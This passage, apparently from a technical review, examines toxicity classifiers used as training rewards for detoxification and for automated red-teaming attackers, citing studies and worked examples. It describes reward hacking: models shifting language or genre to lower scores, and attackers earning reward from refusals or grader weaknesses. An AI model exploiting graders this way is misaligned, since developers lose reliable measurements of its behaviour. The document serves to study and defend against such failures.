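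|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 5.2% | 12% |
| 0.02 | almost 0% | 0.7% | 40% |

The form of the reward also matters. Hugging Face used the classifier's raw output for "neutral", before converting it to a probability, because training went more smoothly. This raw output keeps rising as the toxicity score approaches zero. For a classifier like Detoxify, which computes each score from a sum z, the equivalent reward is −z. Scores of 0.05 and 0.01 differ by only 0.04 in the usual reward but by 1.65 in −z. With β = 1, the unread text's share would reach 32% instead of 6.7%. A developer who uses raw outputs therefore needs to consider differences between low scores, even when all of them look safe.

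Real training may stop far from this optimum. The model learns only from responses it writes, so if it almost never writes in the unread language, it has little chance of receiving the higher reward there. The penalty can also allow large changes. Faal and colleagues started with β at 0.1 and adjusted it during training to aim for a divergence of 18 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If that figure applies to whole responses, it would allow the trained model to almost always write a kind of text that the original model wrote once in 66 million attempts. The shift in the worked example takes about half a nat.

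Under the same formula, training suppresses harmless text that the classifier scores too high. Detoxify scored "I can't forget you" at 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.76. With β = 0.1, training would make the second spelling about 1,500 times rarer relative to the first. This would improve the model's toxicity score in an evaluation that used Detoxify.

### Human ratings after strong detoxification

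The best evidence on how people judge text with low toxicity scores comes from methods other than reinforcement learning. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with Perspective. They also had the model write up to four continuations and kept one with a low score from a separate BERT classifier. The third method, PPLM, used a small toxicity classifier to steer the model as it wrote. With all three combined, the toxicity probability on harmless prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* fell from 0.44 to 0.01.

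The researchers then had people rate 300 continuations for each method or combination they checked, with at least three ratings per continuation. Average human ratings of toxicity fell too, roughly in line with Perspective's scores, so the methods did make the models less toxic. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged that most of the continuations Perspective scored above 0.75 were not toxic. Welbl and colleagues concluded that pushing the scores lower might not reduce toxicity any further.

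This check was better suited to finding false positives than missed toxicity. The researchers deliberately chose more high-scoring continuations. They weighted the ratings to correct for this, but the raters still saw relatively few low-scoring texts, which is where any toxicity the classifier missed would be.

Filtering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.05, leaving 22% of the documents. A model's loss is higher when it assigns a lower probability to the actual words of a text. The filtered model had about the same overall loss as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering raised the loss by 7% on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 and by 34% on those it scored 0.5 or higher.

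The loss rose unevenly across harmless topics. The model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well before filtering, but its loss then rose more for sentences about actresses. It also rose more for sentences about minority ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The largest rise was for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. For tweets, the loss rose more in African-American English than in the white-aligned comparison dialect.

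Perspective's scores were also misleading for the text the filtered model wrote in response to these tweets. The toxicity probability was 0.22 after tweets in African-American English and 0.14 after the others, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity after both, although they judged only 100 continuations for each group.

A model can have a large gap in what it will write even if its loss rises only slightly. Welbl and colleagues proved that a filter that accepts at least a share ε of finished responses can raise the loss per token on an n-token text by at most −ln(ε) / n. A filter that blocked three quarters of all texts about actresses would therefore add no more than 0.028 to the loss per token on a 50-token text.

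*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* reports the same pattern for other methods. Detoxified models became disproportionately worse at predicting harmless tweets in African-American English and tweets that mentioned minorities. The gap grew with stronger detoxification.

Faal and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using a reward classifier that also predicted identities. When they gave the trained model prompts about different genders, races and religions, its continuations had lower Perspective scores for every group. These scores don't show whether the model could still write well about each group, because a model that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned Muslims would also get low scores.

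### From English to other languages

Training a model in one language can change its output in others, because real models use many of the same parameters for different languages. The worked example leaves this out by treating each kind of text separately. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested the effect with about 24,600 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the non-toxic continuation relative to the toxic one and needs no classifier during training. They then tested the models on prompts in 17 languages and scored 25 continuations per prompt with Perspective.

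| Model | Toxicity probability before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

Perplexity here measures how improbable the continuations are under another language model, so a higher figure suggests less fluent text. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained under 2% of their parameters. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

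Li and colleagues traced the transfer to units inside the models that respond to toxic prompts in several languages and make toxic words in several languages more likely. English training made these units less active. This is a good reason to expect that training against an English classifier would also reduce some toxicity in languages the classifier doesn't cover, by an amount that depends on how closely the model links the languages. But the reductions were estimated with Perspective, so they are weak evidence about toxicity that Perspective misses.

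Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, found that the transfer has drawbacks. They trained four chat models and their base versions on English data and measured toxicity in the same way. Training on harmless comments from Jigsaw's 2019 competition made the chat models more toxic in other languages, while DPO made them less toxic. But DPO also made the two versions of Aya less fluent and Llama 3.1 less likely to continue a text in the language of the prompt. DPO reduced toxicity most in these three models.

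In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 continued a German prompt with toxic German before the English training. Afterwards, its continuation was harmless but no longer in German. Switching languages can't explain the lower scores in general, because the researchers counted only continuations in the prompt's language, and the Aya models became less toxic without switching more often.

Some of the reduction seems to come from a change of genre. Two people who read the most and least toxic continuations noticed that the least toxic ones often treated an abusive prompt as a quotation or headline. After DPO, one model continued a string of insults as a news story about a Canadian family. Li and colleagues give similar examples, including a threat that turns into a quotation from a press release. This lowers the continuation's score, but it is an odd way for a chatbot to answer an abusive message.

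Li and colleagues found little damage when they gave BLOOM 7.1B multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. Both studies can be right, because a model may choose correct answers in a language and still write less fluently in it. Anyone who relies on English training should therefore check the model's writing in each language as well as its toxicity score.

The formula predicts that a toxicity reward will make a model switch to a language or to computer code that the classifier can't assess, if such text scores below clean text, the penalty is weak and the model already writes some of it. The German example doesn't confirm this prediction, because DPO involved no classifier that the model could have exploited. Users would also notice an answer in the wrong language, and a second reward for helpfulness would probably discourage it. The model seems more likely to turn to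 implied insults in fluent English, which can score low and still answer the prompt. When a user writes in Hindi, the model can keep its Hindi insults without switching languages, since they earn almost the same reward as polite Hindi.

A reward can also appear to work equally well in two languages until people read the outputs. *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy, 2024) describes an entry in a competition to rewrite toxic messages politely without changing their meaning. The team first trained a Mistral model on pairs of toxic and polite messages, then used PPO with a reward from an XLM-RoBERTa toxicity classifier. The competition's automatic score combined non-toxicity, measured by another XLM-RoBERTa classifier, with similarity to the original message and to a human rewrite.

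| Language | Automatic score | Human score | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.504 | 0.89 | 2nd |
| Russian | 0.508 | 0.70 | 7th |

The system did equally well in both languages on the automatic scores, but people rated its Russian much lower. The classifier used as the reward may not be the cause. The team had 19,700 training examples in English and only 11,100 in Russian, and Mistral may write worse Russian than English. On the development data, the Russian non-toxicity score stayed at 0.80 after PPO, so the reward seems to have changed the Russian output little. The human ratings also covered only 100 texts per language, and the rankings depend on which other teams took part.

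### One classifier in several jobs

Wu et al. and Cao et al. both used Perspective to train their models and then to measure the models' toxicity. This is a fair test of whether a training method can raise a given reward, which was their main question, but a poor test of toxicity. In the worked example, the toxicity rate would be 0.01% according to the classifier that supplied the reward, but 5.2% according to a grader who could read every language.

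Hartmann and colleagues describe how Perspective supplied labels, filtered training data and graded the resulting models, so that its errors were rewarded at each stage. If a classifier overrates the toxicity of friendly messages in African-American English, for example, filtering removes those messages from the training data, and the model learns less of the dialect. Using the classifier's score as a reward then trains the model to avoid what it did learn. When the same classifier grades the model, the absence of the dialect lowers the toxicity rate, so all three steps look successful to the developer.

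Using a second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes, and many toxicity classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's data. Welbl and colleagues filtered responses with a separate BERT model so that Perspective would not both filter and score them, but they trained that model on Civil Comments, a Jigsaw dataset. Faal and colleagues also trained their reward model on Civil Comments and evaluated the result with Perspective. Benchmarks have the same weakness because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, their toxicity labels usually come from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's training data. A classifier that agrees with those labels has learned Jigsaw's scheme, which may or may not capture toxicity.

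A recent replication shows how hard such results are to interpret. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested DExperts, a method that steers GPT-2 while it writes. It uses an "expert" model trained on Jigsaw's non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on the toxic ones. For each possible next word,

- new probability ∝ GPT-2's probability × (expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)^α

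This has the same form as the optimum of the reward loop, with the logarithm of the expert ratio as the reward and α in place of 1/β. Perspective scored every continuation below 0.5 on ordinary web prompts, and 98.5% of those on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements written without slurs. Surana and colleagues treat the drop of 1.5 percentage points as a weakness in DExperts. The real drop could be larger, because Perspective often misses implied hatred. People would have to read the 98.5% to tell how many were harmless.

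## Training attackers to raise the toxicity score, and checks on both kinds of reward

Developers also use toxicity scores as a reward for the opposite purpose, to train a model that provokes toxic answers from another one. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, so that its developers can fix the problem before release. In automated red teaming, a language model called the attacker replaces the human testers, and the model under test is called the target. Training repeats three steps:

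1. The attacker writes a prompt.
2. The target answers it.
3. A toxicity classifier scores the answer, and the attacker's reward rises with the score.

Only the attacker changes during this training. Afterwards, the developer can use the prompts that worked to train the target to answer them better.

Detoxification training rewards a model for toxic text that the classifier misses. Red teaming instead rewards the attacker for false positives, because a harmless answer that scores 0.9 earns the same reward as a vicious one with that score. A rising score can therefore mean either better attacks or harmless text that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic.

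### Why safer targets produce more false alarms

The formula for the optimum of a penalised reward, in which a text's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(reward/β), shows when false alarms take over. Suppose 1% of the attacker's prompts initially draw a harmless answer that the classifier wrongly scores 0.9. Truly toxic answers also score 0.9 and all others score 0.05. With β = 0.1, the optimum for two invented targets is:

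| Answers | Weak target, before | After | Safety-trained target, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 5% | 83% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Harmless, but scored 0.9 | 1% | 17% | 1% | 97% |
| Harmless, scored 0.05 | 94% | 0.3% | 98.99% | 2% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the attacker appears to succeed at least 98% of the time against both targets, but only about 1% of the safety-trained target's flagged answers are actually toxic. Safety training makes toxic answers rarer but may leave false alarms as common as before. Training the attacker removes low-scoring answers but doesn't change the ratio of toxic answers to false alarms, because both earn the same reward.

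### Refusals that scored as toxic

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, ran into this problem. Their attacker was a small GPT-2 model. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one successful prompt, so they used a method called a GFlowNet, which trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

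- reward(x) = s(x)^(1/β) × P₀(x)^(1/γ)

Here s(x) is the geometric mean of the classifier's scores for five of the target's answers to prompt x. P₀(x) is the prompt's probability under a reference copy of the attacker, and including it favours natural-sounding prompts. β and γ set the weights of the score and the probability. With β = 0.1, as in the paper, a score of 0.9 contributes a factor of 0.35 and a score of 0.5 only 0.001. The researchers then collected the prompts that did well on both parts and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them.

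The reward came from a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier for targets without safety training, and from Meta's original Llama Guard for safety-trained targets. To see how much the choice of classifier mattered, the researchers trained an attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat with the RoBERTa classifier instead, and checked the results with Llama Guard. The paper gives four examples.

| Subject of the attacker's request | Llama 2's answer | RoBERTa score | Llama Guard score |
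|---|---|---|---|
| Killing an invented group | Refusal | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Poisoning an invented group | Refusal | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Torturing an invented being | Refusal | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| A video about Nazis | Refusal | 0.72 | 0.01 |

All four answers begin "I cannot fulfill your request", so Llama Guard was right and the attacker had earned high rewards for failed attacks. Two other training methods had the same problem with this classifier against Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, so the GFlowNet wasn't the cause. The formula's second factor didn't prevent the problem, because the requests were fluent. Four examples are too few to show how often this happened.

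According to the paper, the classifier scores the prompt and answer as a pair. If so, the attacker writes part of the text that determines its own reward, and a hateful request can raise the score whatever the target answers. The refusals also repeat words from the requests, such as "torture" and "Nazism", which could raise the score too. Scoring each answer with and without its prompt would show which effect is larger.

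Lee and colleagues report that using Llama Guard as the reward reduced the problem. Llama Guard then flagged Llama 2's answers to about 63% of the attacker's prompts. But because Llama Guard had also supplied the reward, this figure would include any false positives that the attacker had learned to trigger.

Another of their results is more reassuring, because it shows that Llama Guard was responding to the target's answers and not to the prompt alone. An attacker trained against Gemma 2B with a simpler method wrote almost the same prompt every time. Llama Guard flagged 98% of Gemma's answers to these prompts and 91% of a Mistral model's, but none from nine other models. If the prompt alone had triggered the flags, those nine would have had high rates too. Someone would still have to read the flagged answers to confirm that they were harmful.

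Llama Guard is better suited to training attackers than to detoxification. In the test by de Wynter and colleagues, it produced almost no false positives but missed toxicity and insults. An attacker trained to raise its score would find few false positives to exploit, but a model trained to lower the score could keep many of its insults.

### Polite answers and gibberish prompts

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tried to stop attackers from repeating themselves by adding a reward for prompts unlike earlier ones. Nonsense could also earn this reward, but the researchers wanted prompts that a person might type. So in tests on instruction-following targets, they subtracted another classifier's estimate of the probability that the prompt was gibberish. Attackers quickly learned to avoid this penalty, and most of their prompts were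 readable.

The penalty applies to the prompt, so it can't detect a harmless answer with a high score. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the attacker found 196 prompts whose answers counted as toxic. The grader was a RoBERTa model trained on the ToxiGen collection. The paper treats all 196 as successes, but the four examples in its main text are polite:

- An answer telling the user that a language model can't become a doctor scored 94%.
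- One claiming that a Chinese cook has no personal life scored 88%.
- One claiming that children can't support their parents scored 85%.
- One declining to discuss college football because it isn't a real or safe sport scored 51%.

These answers are mostly absurd rather than toxic, although a reader could find the one about the cook demeaning. The other 192 flagged answers may include worse ones. The paper's other instruction-following tests generated about 40,000 prompts each. If this one did too, a false positive rate of 0.5% would be enough to produce 196 flags from a target that never wrote anything toxic.

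Hong and colleagues also had 16 people try to provoke the same model. None of their 100 prompts drew an answer scoring above 0.5. The paper takes this as evidence that automated red teaming is strong, but at the automated attacker's success rate of 0.5%, 100 prompts would draw no such answer about 60% of the time.

If the developer trains the target to refuse every prompt counted as a successful attack, false alarms like these would teach it to refuse harmless questions about careers and sport. Such training would achieve little for the failed attacks on Llama 2 in the ablation by Lee and colleagues, because the model already refused those prompts.

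### Training the classifier on the target's own text

Existing classifiers were trained on people's comments rather than the target model's answers. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) first sampled the target's ordinary output, labelled it, and trained a new classifier on the labelled examples. They then used that classifier to reward the attacker, with a bonus for varied prompts.

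In their toxicity test, they sampled 80,000 sentences from GPT-2 XL and used an existing toxicity classifier instead of human raters to label them. It labelled under 1% of the sentences toxic. They trained five new classifiers on these labels and used them together to supply the attacker's reward. After they trained the attacker, the existing classifier labelled 31% of the target's responses toxic. Without the bonus for variety, the attacker mostly repeated two words and the target produced no toxic text. The 31% is a fair check on whether the five classifiers had learned their labels, but it can't reveal errors in the existing classifier.

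A second test, on false statements, gives clearer evidence that existing data can produce a poor reward. The target was a GPT-3 model, and people labelled 20,000 of its statements as true, false or neither. For comparison, the researchers trained another five classifiers on CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims.

| Classifiers trained on | Ordinary output classified as false | Output classified as false after attack | What the attacked model wrote |
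|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text, with no apparent tendency to be false |
| The target's own labelled statements | 30% | 74% | Political claims, often garbled |

CREAK has only two labels, so its classifiers had to label every text true or false, even text that made no claim. A toxicity classifier has a similar limitation when it scores code or an unfamiliar language, because it has no "can't tell" output.

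A warning sign appeared before the attacker's training began: the CREAK classifiers labeled 61% of ordinary statements false, while people labeled only 22% false. Comparing the classifier with human labels on the target's ordinary output takes little effort and can expose a bad reward early. The 74% in the second row should also be read with caution, because it comes from the classifiers that supplied the reward. When Casper and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels from ChatGPT, the attacker again elicited text with no apparent tendency to be false.

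### Attacks in several languages

Red teaming has since spread beyond English. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes one method that writes prompts mixing languages, another that researchers have adapted for Polish, and a third that holds conversations in several languages. With the third method, the target models became much more vulnerable as conversations grew longer, and tests with single English prompts greatly underestimated the risk.

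These methods depend on a grader that works in every language they use. If an attacker can choose its language and Perspective supplies the reward, it would get a higher reward for drawing German answers, because Perspective overrates the toxicity of German. The target would then look unusually toxic in German. If the classifier misses Hindi insults, a prompt that draws them gets no reward, and the attacker learns to avoid Hindi. A report may therefore show no successful Hindi attacks only because the classifier couldn't recognise them.

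The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual language models, criticises earlier multilingual tests for relying on GPT-4 and Perspective, whose inner workings outsiders can't examine. Its own red-teaming tests use an open multilingual moderation model. This makes the grading easier to inspect and repeat, but the model's errors in each language still need measuring.

*Lost in Localization* (2025) uses red teaming to find such errors in a moderation classifier for Singapore. One language model writes test cases, and another criticises them to produce more false positives and false negatives. A harmless text with a high score is therefore a useful discovery, and people check the test cases. Developers could run a similar search on a toxicity classifier before using it as a reward.

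### A grader kept out of training

The most direct check for both kinds of reward is to score the results with a grader that was not used in training. If the reward keeps improving but the independent grader's scores do not, the model has probably learned to exploit the classifier.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) report a large gap of this kind in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo using the score from OpenAI's moderation service. A language model then judged whether each answer was what the attacker had been assigned to elicit, such as an explanation of a particular crime.

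| Attacker's reward | Flagged by the moderation service | Achieved the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation score | 96% | 0% |
| Moderation score and novelty | 69% | 1% |
| Moderation score, goal and similarity to an example | 89% | 15% |
| The same, with a series of varied attempts | 79–86% | 3% |

The 0% shows that the attacker ignored its assigned goal, but the flagged answers weren't necessarily harmless, since an answer can miss the goal and still be offensive. The attacker's prompts were also nearly identical. In the last two rows the reward included the goal, so the second grader was no longer independent, yet the attackers still concentrated on the moderation score. The researchers averaged the two scores, so an answer with a moderation score of 0.95 and a goal score of 0 still received a reward of 0.475. Multiplying the scores would have given 0. Beutel and colleagues warn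 that an attacker can appear successful by finding weaknesses in the grader rather than the target, which they call an open problem.

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, trained a reward model on Jigsaw's 2019 data and used it to steer other models away from toxic text during generation. They scored the results with Perspective and then with an open toxicity classifier, which ranked the methods in the same order. Using separate classifiers is better than scoring with the reward model itself, but Perspective and the reward model both depend on Jigsaw's labels.

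The main weakness of this check is that both classifiers may make the same errors. Suppose each wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts. If their errors are unrelated, the second will flag only 2% of the first one's false alarms, and the two will disagree on the rest. If both learned the same mistake from the same labels, the second may flag nearly all of those false alarms. Agreement between two versions of Detoxify is therefore weak evidence that a text is toxic.

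The grader also becomes less independent if a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that the grader scores best. The final test then needs a different grader or human raters.

### Which texts people should read

Human readers can catch errors that every classifier shares. When checking an attacker, they should start with the answers that earned the highest rewards. If none of 50 randomly chosen flagged answers is toxic, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all flagged answers are. Readers can therefore detect in an afternoon that an attacker has learned to produce false alarms.

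Checking a detoxification reward requires reading more texts than checking an attacker's reward, because high-reward texts have low toxicity scores and few such texts are toxic. If 0.5% of them are toxic, a random sample of 50 will contain no toxic texts about 78% of the time. Reading about 600 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

In red teaming too, reading only high-reward texts misses abuse that the classifier scores low. A prompt that elicits such abuse earns almost no reward, so the attacker writes fewer prompts like it as training continues. To find these prompts, readers need a sample of low-scoring answers from early in training. Human labels are imperfect too. In the test with false statements, Casper's two annotators gave the same label only 60.5% of the time.

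Recording refusals separately helps readers decide which answers to check. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses separate labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. An answer labelled as both harmful and a refusal deserves a closer look. This check would have caught the four refusals by Llama 2, but not the polite answers in the study by Hong and colleagues that weren't refusals. It also depends on a reliable refusal label, which a search for phrases such as "I cannot" doesn't provide.

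### Language, format, fluency and length

A language-identification program can record which language a model writes in before and after training. If answers to German prompts increasingly arrive in English, the toxicity score may be falling because the language changed, not because the answers are less toxic. The program won't flag a model that answers Hindi prompts with Hindi insults, because the language matches the prompt. It may also mislabel short texts, romanised Hindi and sentences that mix languages.

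A penalty for answering in a different language from the prompt would lower the reward for a correct translation, a quotation in the original language or a natural reply to someone who mixes English and Tamil. Recording language changes and having people read a sample of them is safer than making them part of the reward.

Toxicity rates should also be reported separately for each language and format, such as prose, code and tables, because an overall average can hide poor results in a small group. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that one version of its guard model has an average F1 of 83.1 over 17 languages, but scores 88.4 in Spanish, 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi. Separate rates show where to look for a problem but don't correct the classifier's errors, so Hindi speakers still need to check a low rate in Hindi.

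Fluency measures detect when a model is getting its reward by producing broken text. Troshin and colleagues measured perplexity with a larger language model and compared steered writing as a whole with unsteered writing. Such measures miss fluent refusals and polite text that the classifier wrongly flags as toxic, and they can penalise dialect and mixed languages. The documentation for the gibberish detector that Hong and colleagues used lists "22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai" as an example of word salad, and the detector might also label some romanised Hindi that way.

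Changes in length can reveal other shortcuts. The attackers in the OpenAI study could make prompts look more varied by adding arbitrary text, so the researchers reduced the reward for long prompts. In detoxification, a developer should watch for answers that shrink to a bland sentence, and for answers that grow past the classifier's token limit, where toxic text doesn't lower the reward. Length alone doesn't show whether an answer is padded or detailed, so developers can use it only to choose which texts to read.

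### Ensembles and retraining

An ensemble combines the scores of several classifiers, which makes it harder for a model to get a high reward by exploiting one classifier's mistake. The safest way to combine the scores depends on the purpose. If two classifiers score a text 0.9 and 0.1, a developer training a less toxic model can use 0.9 instead of the average of 0.5, so that text gets a high reward only when both classifiers score it low. To train an attacker, the developer can use the lower score, so that an answer must score high on both. However, using the higher score discourages more harmless text, and using the lower one doesn't reward the attacker for abuse that only one classifier detects.

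Ensembles help little when their members have learned the same thing. The five CREAK classifiers were trained on the same data, and the attacker still raised the share of text they classified as false to 95%. A better ensemble would combine classifiers trained on different labels, languages and kinds of text.

Retraining the classifier on the model's new outputs addresses errors as they appear. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes a weekly cycle in which outside testers attack a guarded system for four days, then the developers spend three days selecting successful attacks and retraining the guard. A similar cycle could work for a toxicity reward if people label the high-reward texts and the developer adds them to the classifier's training data.

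This fixes only the errors that someone recognises. Testers who don't speak Hindi are unlikely to report a missed Hindi insult, and further training may expose new mistakes in the updated classifier. Difficult cases are far more common in the new examples than in ordinary text, so the developer should mix in ordinary outputs and check the calibration again. As with Perspective, the developer also has to rescore earlier models' outputs with each new version.
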